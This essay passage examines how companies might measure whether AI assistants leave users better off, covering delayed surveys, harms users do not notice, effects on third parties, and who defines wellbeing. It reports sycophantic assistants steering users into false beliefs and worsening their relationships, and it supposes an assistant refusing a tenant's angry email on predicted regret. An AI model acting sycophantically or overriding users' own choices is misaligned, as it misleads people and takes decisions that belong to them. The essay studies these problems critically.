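Users can report only the harms they know about. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, people whom a chatbot had helped into false beliefs mostly kept them, so if surveyed a week later they would probably say the assistant had left them better off. If such conversations are as rare as one in 1,300, then 25,000 answers would include only about 19 of them, too few to notice. Somebody in hospital after a crisis is unlikely to answer. To detect harms like these, a company would still need conversation classifiers and reports from doctors or families.

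A week is also too short for users to notice a slow loss. A student who has an assistant write her essays might want the same help every week until she fails an exam. Askell and colleagues say it matters whether the person wants to improve her own abilities, since many people who ask for code don't want to learn to write it. The survey could include a second question about this for students, but they would still answer it before the exam.

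User surveys leave out other people affected by an assistant's help. Suppose an assistant helps a tenant write a furious email to her landlord about a broken boiler. The boiler gets mended and she would want the same help again, so the survey records a success. The landlord, who is not surveyed, may already have ordered a part and been waiting for it when the email arrived. In experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found a larger version of this problem, because the advice that people rated more highly made them less willing to apologise. Cheng has also warned that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, even though such friction can be productive in healthy relationships (Stanford University, 2026).

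A longer trial suggests that such effects can build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about things they were considering or had done, many of them unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. The comparison between the AI groups is the most informative, because the people without an AI also missed 12 occasions to think about their problems.

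That study measured how users felt about other people. To measure how other people felt about the users, researchers could recruit couples or pairs of friends, randomly assign one member of each pair to use an assistant, and survey the other. Both would have to consent, so this would suit an occasional trial but not a weekly survey.

### Whose judgement sets the standard

A company that measures whether people are better off may start deciding for them what "better off" means. OpenAI gives this as a reason for having its models follow instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it wrote that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A wellbeing scale carries some of the same risk. Someone who leaves a comfortable job to care for a dying parent may score lower for a year without ever doubting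 her choice, but a company optimizing the scale would have reason to discourage her from making it.

Asking the user later largely avoids this, because she judges the help after living with the result. The company still chooses the wording and the delay, and an assistant that has shaped a user's beliefs may also have shaped the judgement she gives a week later. These problems are better reasons to publish the question and have outsiders ask different ones than to return to thumbs-up ratings, which have the same problems and are collected before the user knows how things turned out.

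The objection is stronger when a company predicts a user's later judgement and acts on it before she has made it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 tenants who send such an email regret it. An assistant that refused to write it would spare those 60 the regret, but it would override the other 40, who know their landlords and were right to be furious. An assistant that wrote the email and added a sentence about how the landlord might react would give all 100 a few more seconds of reading and let each decide. The Model Spec takes the second approach. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model may raise such considerations but should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

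The delayed survey could test whether that sentence helps. If tenants who saw it, including those who sent the furious email anyway, were more likely than the holdout group to want the same help again, the company would have evidence that the sentence left them better off by their own later judgement.
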